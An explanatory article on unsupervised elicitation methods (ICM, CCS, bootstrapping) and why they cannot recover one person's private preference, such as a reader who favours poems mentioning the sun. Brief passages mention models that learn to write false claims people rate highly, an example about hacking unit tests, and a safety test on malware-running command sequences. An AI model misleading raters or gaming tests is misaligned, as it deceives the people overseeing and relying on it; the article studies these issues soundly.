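# Eliciting one person's idiosyncratic preferences from a language model without labeled examples from that person

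## What does it mean to elicit a preference without labels from the person?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can judge text as well as write it. Developers use them to decide which of two answers is more helpful, whether a claim is true, or which article a particular reader would rather open. Usually someone first provides examples labeled with the right judgments. Researchers have also built methods that don't need labeled examples, but how well these work depends heavily on what the model judges.

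Suppose a reader prefers any poem that mentions the sun. She gives a model two poems, one about a sunrise and one about a harbor at night, and asks which is better. She doesn't mention the sun, and the model has no examples of poems she has marked as liked or disliked. It can spot the word "sun" and may be good at comparing meter and imagery, but it has no evidence that the word decides her choice. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this preference in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that fit together. It matched training on correct labels when the task was to judge truthfulness or mathematics, but did no better than random guessing on the poems.

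### The terms of a labeling task

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given "Roses are red, violets are", it continues with "blue". Companies turn base models into assistants by training them further on demonstrations and human ratings. Wen and colleagues mostly use base models, so any ability these models have to recognize a good poem comes from learning to predict text.

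A label is the answer attached to an item, such as "true" on the claim that San Francisco gets less rainfall than Boston. In a comparison, the item is a pair of texts, and the label records which one somebody prefers. One comparison in the same study is between two replies to a request for a sudoku puzzle. The first reply says a puzzle is attached, and the second describes a nine-by-nine grid and how to start filling it in. The label records whether the first reply is more helpful and harmless than the second.

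Golden labels are the labels researchers treat as correct when they score a method, though they can still be a matter of opinion. For comparisons like the sudoku one, Wen and colleagues had four people label each test item and used the majority vote as the golden label. For one person's taste, the golden labels are that person's own choices, such as the sunrise over the harbor.

Accuracy is the share of items on which a method agrees with the golden labels. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely answers and 25% with four. In an experiment on blog posts in the same study, each item paired a post by a man with a post by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Chance level was 50%, human annotators got 60%, and ICM got about 80%.

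Scores near chance are hard to interpret when the test set is small. In a hypothetical test of 100 comparisons, a fair coin would agree with between 40 and 60 of the golden labels about 96% of the time. A score of 55% on that test would therefore be almost no evidence that a method predicts the person's preferences better than chance.

### Two tasks that share a name

Researchers use "elicit" for two jobs that have little in common apart from the word.

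One sense of "elicit" is to bring out a concept that the model already has. People have written a great deal about what is true, what is rude and which proofs are valid, and a model that predicts this text well must have learned much of it. Wen and colleagues reason that the model should therefore have little left to learn about such concepts in later training. It still has to be made to apply the right concept to the task. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation when they use only unlabeled examples and a pretrained model.

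In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical study of methods that elicit answers without labels, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the supervision comes from the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers before it has any labels for the task. On their account, the methods should succeed when the prior is a good approximation to the process that produced the right answers. That is plausible for arithmetic, but there is no reason to expect it for the habits of one poetry reader.

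Researchers use unsupervised elicitation because human labels are expensive and, on hard tasks, often wrong. The annotators who scored 60% on the blog posts would have provided poor training labels for a model capable of 80%. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that models trained with human supervision can copy human mistakes and learn to write false claims that people rate highly. Both problems may grow as models take on work that people can hardly check.

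The forerunner of ICM dates from 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. CCS turns each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It then fits a simple function that converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. Writing p⁺ for the "yes" statement and p⁻ for the "no" statement, the function has to make this quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

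(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to one, and the right-hand term penalizes uncertainty. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.25. Neither term uses labels. Across ten datasets, and averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward one answer. A similar classifier trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of the available information. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading scored better, which requires a small amount of outside information.

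Elicitation can also mean finding out a fact about a person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a model question its users. They treat each person's preferences as a separate task, so recommending articles to Pat is a different task from recommending the same articles to Avery. Their three domains were online articles, the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a form should accept. None of these has a single correct behavior that a model could have learned in pretraining. Each participant spent up to five minutes using a system to state their preferences. The participant and the model then separately labeled new items, and the score measured how well their labels agreed.

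*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) still uses "elicit" to mean asking the user for missing information. This is one of five actions available to the assistant, along with acting on a known preference, checking it, hedging, and changing course after new evidence.

An assistant may need to ask what a person wants because the same question can call for different answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who type the same question about the best treatment for lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple guidance. The ideal reply for either would be a poor fit for the other, and even perfect medical knowledge would not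 tell a model which of them was asking.

Some projects combine elicitation with new data from people. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) use ICM to draw out what a base model already holds about the values of described groups, such as the people of one country. For groups that the model represents poorly, they then collect human answers to the questions on which it is least certain. These answers add information that ICM cannot supply, because ICM can only rearrange what is already in the model.

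One practical way to tell the jobs apart is to ask whether more skill would help. A model that reasons better will judge proofs better, but finer literary judgment won't bring a model closer to the sun rule. It might even lead the model further from it, since good critics do not rank poems that way.

The distinction is easy to miss because Wen and colleagues explain the poem result by salience, which is how readily a model uses a concept when it is shown a task. Salience also covers a milder problem, in which the prompt names the wanted concept but the model uses a more prominent one. Canavan and colleagues found this when they tested several methods on political statements that can be sorted by factual correctness or by political stance. Most of the methods sorted by stance even when the prompt specified correctness. With the poems, the model has the concept of the sun, but nothing in the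 prompt indicates that it should use that concept rather than the sea or rhyme.

### Shared concepts and private criteria

A shared concept is one that many people use and write about, so a model can learn it from text. Truthfulness and helpfulness are examples, though helpfulness is vague. A private criterion is a rule behind one person's preferences that the model cannot infer from any information available to it.

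A preference is "private" here when the model lacks information about it, which has little to do with how unusual the preference is. A model may well have learned the strange taste of a critic who has praised lighthouse poems in print for thirty years. But a common taste can be private. If half of all readers like short poems and half like long ones, the model has no basis for predicting which a particular reader prefers until it has information about her that indicates it.

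Most real preferences mix the two. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017), people recruited online rated haiku and sonnets. They disagreed strongly about which poems appealed to them most, yet across readers, vivid imagery contributed most to a poem's appeal. The readers rated vividness themselves, so even this shared rule depends on personal judgment. Two people can both love vivid poems and find different poems vivid.

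Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured how much of people's taste in pictures is shared and how much is private, meaning that it differs from person to person. Women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart, which let the researchers separate stable taste from noise. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste made up about 75% of taste in the paintings and 40% in the faces. These figures measure how much people differ. How much of that difference a model can't predict depends on what other information it has.

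Preferences between chatbot answers may be more widely shared. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of a whole population's preferences and added a separate term for each user. The added terms did not reliably improve prediction on two real datasets. Individual tastes could still exist but be weaker, or take a form that the method does not capture.

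So the sun rule is an extreme case, which Wen and colleagues chose deliberately to make the task impossible. For an actual person, a model that captures only widely shared preferences can score above chance without having learned anything about that person, because their preferences partly overlap with most people's.

One of the two reasons for avoiding human labels, that they can be wrong, is also much weaker for private preferences. An expert can correct an annotator's mistake in a proof, but nobody can overrule the poetry reader on what she enjoys. Her labels may be noisy. Leder and colleagues found that people's ratings of the same paintings a week apart correlated at 0.71 on average. But nobody else can provide better labels. The other reason still applies, because labeling takes her time and patience.

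### What the model may have

Wen and colleagues define the unsupervised problem as estimating labels from the inputs alone. When the labels are one person's preferences, the model can use only the unlabeled texts, a description of the task, and what it learned from other people's writing. Anything else from or about that person counts as further information.

| What the model has | For the poetry reader | Within the condition? |
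|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled texts | Pairs of poems with no choice marked | Yes |
| A task description | "Pick the better poem" | Yes |
| Knowledge from other people's writing | Criticism, anthologies, arguments about verse | Yes |
| Labeled examples | Twenty pairs with her choice marked | No |
| A profile | Her age, country and profession | No, information about her |
| A stated rule | "I like poems that mention the sun" | No, information from her |
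| Observed behavior | The poems she saved last month | No, information from her |

Taken literally, the phrase would also cover a system that has her profile or her own statement of the rule, since neither is a labeled example. The statement alone would be enough to predict her choice in every pair of poems where only one mentions the sun. But then she, or someone who knows her, has supplied the missing fact in another form. Good predictions from such a system are evidence about the value of that information, but they don't show what a model can work out from unlabeled poems.

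Data from other people is a borderline case. Bose and colleagues use the complete preference profiles of many users to learn which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples. None of this data comes from the new user, so the method meets the condition of using no labels from that person, although it is not fully unsupervised. Until the new user answers a question, the data supports only a guess at what people typically want from that kind of task.

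The unlabeled texts can also carry information about the person if she chose them. With poems from her own bookshelf, a model could detect how many feature the sun, whereas poems drawn at random from an anthology would reveal nothing about her. Her choice of texts is observed behavior, even if no one has labeled her preferences.

The task description needs the same scrutiny, since every method uses one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues concede in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short post about their work, that ICM still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles), because the algorithm alone gives limited control over the model's final behavior. "Pick the poem that a lover of bright skies would enjoy" already states most of this reader's preference, so it belongs with the stated rules, unlike "Pick the better poem", which contains nothing about the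 reader.

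## How does a language model label data by checking its own consistency?

ICM uses a base model and a task description to label a set of unlabeled items. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. If a prompt contains twenty claims marked "True" or "False" and then an unmarked one, the model assigns a probability to each possible label for the last claim. ICM uses these probabilities to measure how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and it searches for the set of labels that the model can predict best in this way.

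### The score

Wen and colleagues write D for the labeled items, xᵢ for one item and yᵢ for its label. To score a label, they put every other labeled item in the prompt and take the probability the model gives to yᵢ. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items in D)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible sum is zero, which would mean the model gave every label a probability of 1. A sum near zero suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model has learned, because otherwise the model would be unlikely to predict each label so well from the others.

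There is a cheap way to get a good sum, which is to put the same label on everything. A model that has just seen a hundred claims marked "True" will expect "True" again, whatever the next claim is. ICM therefore also counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if the labels on two items contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The rules are simple. Two solutions to the same math problem can't both be true if they end in different answers, and "A is better than B" can't be true together with "B is better than A". The full score is

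U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

### Four statements about lying and cheating

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about lying and about hacking unit tests. A unit test is a small program that checks whether other code works, and hacking it means getting the code to pass without fixing it. In their example, the labels False, True, False, True score well. The wording and probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

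1. Lying to a user is fine.
2. Lying to a user is wrong.
3. Hacking a unit test is fine.
4. Hacking a unit test is wrong.

| Labels on 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × sum of logarithms | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
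| False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |

The bottom row labels lying as wrong and hacking tests as acceptable. These labels break no rule, but people who object to one kind of cheating usually object to the other, so the model has trouble predicting the labels from one another. The set that marks everything "True" is as predictable as the winning set and scores lower only because it contains two contradictory pairs, each of which the double sum counts twice.

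The labeling that approves of both lying and hacking flips every label in the winning one and is equally consistent. It scores worse here only because we assume the model has read more text condemning lies than praising them. The choice between the two labelings therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

A four-point penalty is also small. With α at 50, a fall in the probability of one label from 90% to 83% lowers the score as much. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

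### The search

Four statements have only 16 possible labelings, but for 2,560 items the number of labelings is 771 digits long. ICM can't try every labeling, so it uses a search inspired by simulated annealing. That technique accepts some changes for the worse early on, and fewer later, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early solution.

The search starts with about eight items, chosen at random and given random labels. Wen and colleagues found this number by trial and error. With no labeled items, the model had too little context to infer the task, and its labels were about as accurate as chance. With random labels on every item, the search often failed to recover from the bad initial labels.

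The algorithm then picks one item in each round. It may pick an item that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. It is up to a hundred times as likely to pick an unlabeled item that is logically connected to a labeled one, such as another solution to the same math problem. The model receives all the other labeled items as context and gives the chosen item the label to which it assigns the highest probability.

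That label may contradict an existing one. If so, the algorithm tries every combination of labels for the pair that would remove the contradiction, and adopts the best combination if it improves the score. It does this before deciding whether to keep the new label, because a correct label can contradict several wrong ones and might otherwise be rejected.

Finally, the algorithm compares the score before and after the change. It keeps any change that raises the score. If the score changes by Δ and Δ is not positive, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the "temperature". In round n,

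T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

so the temperature is 10 in the first round and about 1.3 in the thousandth. As an illustrative calculation, take a new label with a probability of 90% that leaves the predictability of the other labels unchanged. By the published formula it lowers the score by about 5.3 points, because each added label brings another negative logarithm. The algorithm would keep it 59% of the time in round 1 but less than 2% of the time in round 1,000. Late in the search, a label survives mainly by making other labels easier to predict.

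The method needs all the labeled items to fit in one prompt, which rules out long texts. For large datasets, Wen and colleagues replace prompting with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters. They split the data into parts, fine-tune a copy of the model on all but one, and use it to relabel the remaining part. Where the labels of related items contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the label with the highest confidence and changes the others to agree with it.

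### Results on known tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM mainly on base versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K verification is the task of judging whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. Alpaca consists of comparisons between chatbot replies, like the sudoku one. After ICM labeled the training items, the researchers fine-tuned the model on those labels and measured its accuracy on new items.

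| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K verification | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| Training items | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 2,971 | 933 |
| No examples or training | about 60% | about 48% | about 50% |
| CCS | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| ICM labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Provided labels | 92.0% (golden) | 78.1% (golden) | 65.5% (human) |

CCS, the forerunner of ICM, checks only that the answers to each question are confident and opposite. ICM also requires labels on different questions to predict one another, and it did far better on all three tasks. It also beat training on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model OpenAI released in 2024. Training on those labels gave scores of 81.9%, 75.1% and 65.2%.

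The Alpaca comparison makes ICM look a little better than it is, because ICM beat a noisy set of labels. The provided training labels came from one annotator per item, while the test labels came from four-person votes. On the blog posts, golden labels led to 80.5%, barely more than ICM's 79.7%.

The researchers thought these results looked too good. The findings held up when they reran the experiments, removed the golden labels from the data file before running the algorithm, and had a coauthor repeat the work on a different model with separate code.

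The TruthfulQA figure may still be too high. In a January 2026 ablation study of ICM, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out that the consistency rule for this dataset used the golden labels: answers to the same question had to share a label if their golden labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the rule groups the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg together. If the model confidently labels one of them wrong, the others must get the same label. This leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately lower accuracy on TruthfulQA when they dropped the consistency rules. On Alpaca, dropping the rules nearly always led to every example getting the same label.

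Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that further training can favor the better ones. Trained on 5,000 comparisons labeled by ICM, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.69 accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.79. Both did better than the same models trained on 512 human labels. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead on Haiku but fell behind on Sonnet. Part of the difference came from two hard test sets where most of the reward models scored near chance. Sonnet reached 0.66 on them after training on the human labels, so those labels supplied something that ICM had not elicited from the model.

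An assistant trained with an unsupervised reward model won 60% of its comparisons with an assistant trained on human labels. Both were small research versions. The public release of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the same assistant trained on human labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, later applied ICM to moral judgments. It tested four open-weight models on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels agreed with the human judgments at least 81% of the time with every model. On a second benchmark, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on items about everyday right and wrong, but only from 49% to 60% on items labeled "utilitarian".

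Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible explanation is that the answers depend more on taste. One item is about which is more pleasant, playing hide-and-seek with a little brother who giggles every time he is caught, or playing until he is tired enough to nap without whining. People could reasonably disagree about that, and it is closer to a matter of taste than whether it was wrong to feed expired meat to the neighbor's dog.

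The same study found that ICM cut the rate at which models failed to affirm human rights for various groups, from about 12% for the base models to about 4%. This result is harder to interpret because the test rewards a model for affirming every statement, so labeling everything "True" would look like an improvement.

### Whether the labels have to be right

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy alone explains how well ICM's labels work on these tasks. They made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had its errors scattered at random, and prompts with ICM's labels gave substantially better results. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, match the model's own understanding of the task, so the model can find a pattern in them that random errors would obscure.

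Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with labels for the views of described groups. They altered ICM's labels five times, keeping accuracy within half a percentage point each time, and averaged the results. The original labels did about eight points better than the altered ones on two sets of survey questions and somewhat better on two other datasets. ICM needs a model that already has the relevant knowledge. Across three families of models, it recovered most of the benefit of golden labels in most cases, but with OLMo-3-7B, one of the smallest models, its examples gave worse results than no examples on three of the four datasets.

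A set of labels can help more than its accuracy suggests. ICM can also recover from wrong initial labels. When Wen and colleagues mislabeled all the initial items on TruthfulQA, the final accuracy fell only moderately. But neither result shows that the elaborate search is necessary, and the ablation study suggests that much of it isn't.

Shrivastava and colleagues began with the simplest method they could think of. They put a few training items in the prompt, randomly labeled half of them "True" and half "False", and had the model label the test items. This recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many correctly labeled examples. If those two prompts scored 50% and 70%, for example, random labels would score between about 61% and 69%.

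The benefit varied by task. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of golden examples. On GSM8K, random labels peaked at about 61% with four examples, while golden ones reached about 68% with sixteen. On the blog posts, random labels did worse than no examples at all.

The researchers then added bootstrapping, or repeated self-labeling. The model labels some items without examples, and those labels become the examples for the next batch. Between rounds, the researchers removed contradictions, as ICM does. This combination recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. Starting with the items the model was most confident about added little.

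None of these methods computes mutual predictability, the quantity at the center of ICM. They may still increase it, because the model chooses each new label to fit the labels already in the prompt, but the results don't show that a method needs to optimize it directly. The follow-up work left a researcher supervising it more skeptical that mutual predictability is the main reason ICM works, according to the researcher's comment on the ICM announcement by Wen and colleagues. The follow-up team also built a version of the idea that reads a model's activations, and it performed about as well as CCS.

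Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble getting ICM itself to work. Using the official code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, they saw the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy rose to about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. In real use, nobody could stop the algorithm at the peak, because they wouldn't have the golden labels needed to find it. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

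ICM was also slow. Each round runs the model once for every item labeled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items took hours on four high-end Nvidia chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The original prompts for the baselines ended in a stray space. Llama normally treats a word and the space before it as one unit, so in its training text a space on its own is usually followed by a number. Removing the space slightly improved the results with no examples and had a larger benefit with random labels. Some of ICM's apparent lead over simple prompting may therefore come from a formatting error. The error doesn't affect the comparison with fine-tuning on golden labels in the same way, because fine-tuning can teach a model to handle an odd format.

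Golden labels regained their advantage with more training data. Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 training items per task, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. With about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by roughly ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve and some fell to between 50% and 55%. The team didn't test ICM at that size. The team's explanation is that a large training run teaches the model something new, whereas a small one mostly brings out what it can already do.

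Even the small-scale results come from favorable conditions. Canavan and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it gave similar accuracy with much less compute. When they added a note to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, accuracy fell by more than ten points for most of the methods they tested. Changing the tense of a solution lowered accuracy by no more than two points for most methods. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value statements, which have no agreed answer, as on arithmetic.

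### Recognizing a task and learning one

The success of random labels was partly expected. Min, Lyu and colleagues had reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that replacing the correct labels of a prompt's examples with random ones hurt performance only slightly across a range of tasks. A random label gives no information about the right answer for its item, so the examples must help in some other way.

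*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of items and labels in the prompt. A set of movie reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" is enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if every label is wrong. In task learning, the model learns a new rule from how particular items are paired with particular labels, so the labels have to be informative. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one part of a text to another.

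The methods that use few or no golden labels seem to work mostly by helping the model recognize a task it can already do. On Alpaca, the model needs little more than a few randomly labeled examples, which show it that it is comparing replies and should answer "True" or "False". On GSM8K, golden examples beat random ones by about seven points, but bootstrapping closes much of that gap with labels the model produces itself, so the extra information was already in the model. The gains from 30,000 golden labels, by contrast, appear to come from knowledge that the model lacked.

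The task description also helps the model recognize the intended concept. In the same discussion of the Wen and colleagues announcement, another researcher who tried to replicate ICM reported that consistency and the concept named in the prompt, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", seemed to matter much more than mutual predictability. The researcher periodically asked the model to explain how it was sorting the items. On TruthfulQA, it described one group as factually correct and the other as myths and misconceptions, which is the distinction the benchmark is designed to test.

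The same person then ran the method on a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. It separated restraint and self-care from assertive, duty-bound action. This is an informal report of one run, but the result is what one would expect if the method finds a prominent way to divide the items. Someone who cared only about whether a dilemma involved family would have received consistent labels for a distinction they hadn't asked about.

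## What happened when the preference was arbitrary?

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a made-up preference, a strong liking for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, write pairs of poems, and they designed the prompts and filtered the results so that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". The golden label always favored that poem. They then gave the pairs to Llama 70B, with no instruction except to judge which poem was better.

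ICM did no better than random guessing. The researchers had expected this, since the model had no information about their taste and its judgments of poem quality have nothing to do with the sun. They report the result in one sentence, without giving an accuracy or the number of pairs.

Knowing the number of pairs would help, because a small test can miss a small effect. With 1,000 pairs, guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so a method that was right 55% of the time would usually stand out, but not with only 100 pairs. The published description therefore rules out a large success, but the model's taste may still overlap slightly with the sun rule.

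### How orderly labels can score 50%

Labels that score at chance level may still follow a consistent rule. Suppose the model took "better" to mean "richer in imagery" and sorted 1,000 pairs by that rule without error. If the sun poem had the richer imagery in 500 of the pairs, the labels would agree with the golden ones exactly half the time, just as random labels would on average.

Wen and colleagues don't report what rule, if any, ICM's labels followed. The labels probably did follow one, because ICM searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, and language models have fairly regular preferences. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose when several answers would do, as with a name for a child. They found regularities in the choices, but seemingly unimportant changes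 to a question could radically change which option the models tended to prefer. If that holds for poems, "Which poem is better?" and "Which poem is more enjoyable?" might produce two different sets of labels, and neither would contain any information about the reader.

Wen and colleagues tested one made-up rule, and another might also have given a different result. The model in the example would have produced excellent labels for a reader whose secret rule was "the poem with the richer imagery", but nearly all of its labels would have been wrong for a reader who disliked imagery. Both preferences are as private as the sun rule, and the model would have matched one of them by luck. Accuracy should average out to chance over many rules if each rule is as likely as its opposite.

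### A test designed to fail

The researchers designed the task to be impossible for unsupervised elicitation, so ICM's failure was unsurprising, but it is useful as a control. The same algorithm, with a model of the same size, had come within about a percentage point of golden labels on TruthfulQA. If it had also done well on the poems, the most likely explanation would have been a mistake, such as golden labels leaking into the search or the sun poems being better written than the others. The chance-level score is some evidence that ICM's successes elsewhere depend on what the model already knows about the task.

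The experiment is less informative about real readers, since no person took part. Every golden label came from a word filter, so the "preference" was perfectly consistent, and exactly one poem in each pair satisfied it. A real reader with the same taste would see many pairs in which both poems mentioned the sun, or neither did, and would have to choose on other grounds, some of which a model might be able to predict.

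One chat model wrote all the poems, and the researchers report results for only one base model, from the Llama family. Other base models would be easy to try but probably wouldn't change the results much, because the missing information is about the reader.

Nobody seems to have published a replication or tested ICM on another invented private criterion. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, used the other four datasets from the original study but left out the poems. Mahbub and colleagues studied the values of described groups. Alizadeh and colleagues used moral judgments that many people share, and the creators of one of their benchmarks had discarded ambiguous items and required, for example, that four out of five raters agree. That filter removes most cases where the right answer depends on whom you ask. The direct evidence that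 ICM fails on a private criterion is therefore a single experiment, although there is a strong argument that its result was inevitable.

### What the labels track instead

Canavan and colleagues measured what a method's labels match when they don't match the intended concept, though they didn't test private preferences. They could measure this because the items in some of their datasets have golden labels for two different concepts.

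One of these datasets, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for both factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. The researchers wrote two prompts that had Llama 8B judge whether a claim about the statement was true. The claim was that the statement was politically left-wing in one prompt and factually correct in the other. With the stance prompt, the labels each method produced agreed more with stance than with correctness. With the correctness prompt, this was still true for all but one type of method. Sorting the statements perfectly by stance would match the correctness labels about as often as guessing, which makes this a real-data version of the imagery example.

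The methods that avoided the problem on LIAR used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the model's activations varied most, then took a weighted sum of the scores from many of those directions.

Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result with a different exception. One prompt described a comment as toxic and another described it as sexually explicit. With the sexual explicitness prompt, every method except bootstrapping (repeated self-labeling) produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping followed the prompt here but had failed on LIAR, while the PCA combinations failed on Civil Comments. Someone with a new dataset and no golden labels would have had no good way to choose between them.

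In a LessWrong post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that they could steer the methods toward one concept or the other only through the prompt, because they had no training labels. The poetry reader can also steer only through her prompt, which doesn't mention the sun.

Labels from an easier task didn't solve the problem either. Canavan and colleagues trained one classifier on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would learn a general notion of truth. On LIAR, it also sorted statements by stance.

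The researchers hypothesize that the methods label mainly by whichever feature is most salient to the model. Their math experiments support this. Adding a professor's endorsement of one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Changing a solution's punctuation, for instance by replacing periods with exclamation points, changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points. Language models are trained on many texts in which professors are right, but that training gives them less basis for connecting exclamation points with arithmetic.

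A salient feature can also be trivial. In another experiment, the models judged sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when half of the training sequences were safe. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so sorting them by length would do little to separate them. Length would also be an obvious feature to check in a set of poems.

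Llama 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might follow prompts like these more closely. But that wouldn't help with the poems, because "better" didn't specify which preference to follow. Wen and colleagues describe the poem result as a limit on salience, but they also write that their algorithm has "no way" to discover the preference, which means the obstacle would remain even if the model detected the sun in every poem.

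### Confident answers to questions of opinion

When a model has no evidence about which of two poems a person prefers, its best answer is a 50% probability for each. Canavan and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods express that kind of uncertainty, using political opinions instead of poems.

The researchers mixed solutions to grade-school math problems with political claims, and had Llama 70B judge both. One political question was how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and the answer was that it is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They had used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the claims so that none was objectively right or wrong. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and political claims in between.

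They measured this by comparing how widely the two kinds of scores were spread. G stands for the scores on math, P for the scores on politics, and μ for the average of each set. Var is the variance, which is large when scores lie far from their average.

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Suppose half the arithmetic solutions are correct and score +4, and the incorrect half score −4, so the variance is 16. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 8/8, or 100%. If half of the political claims score +4 and the other half −4, relative confidence falls to 8/16, or 50%, because the method separates the political claims as widely as the arithmetic solutions.

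Every method without labels for the task itself scored below 60%. Some of them ranked a correct math solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but showed no sign that they could distinguish questions of fact from questions of opinion.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapping was good at math, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

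Those labels would match a committed liberal's preferences very well, but a committed conservative would disagree with nearly all of them. The method had no information about either person, so it would have given both the same labels with the same confidence. If half the users were liberal and half conservative, its average accuracy would be about 50%, because it would be nearly always right for the liberals and nearly always wrong for the conservatives.

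The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. Math solutions look so different from political claims that some methods could separate them by source, which would be harder with a more uniform set of questions. The researchers also ran only bootstrapping, not ICM.

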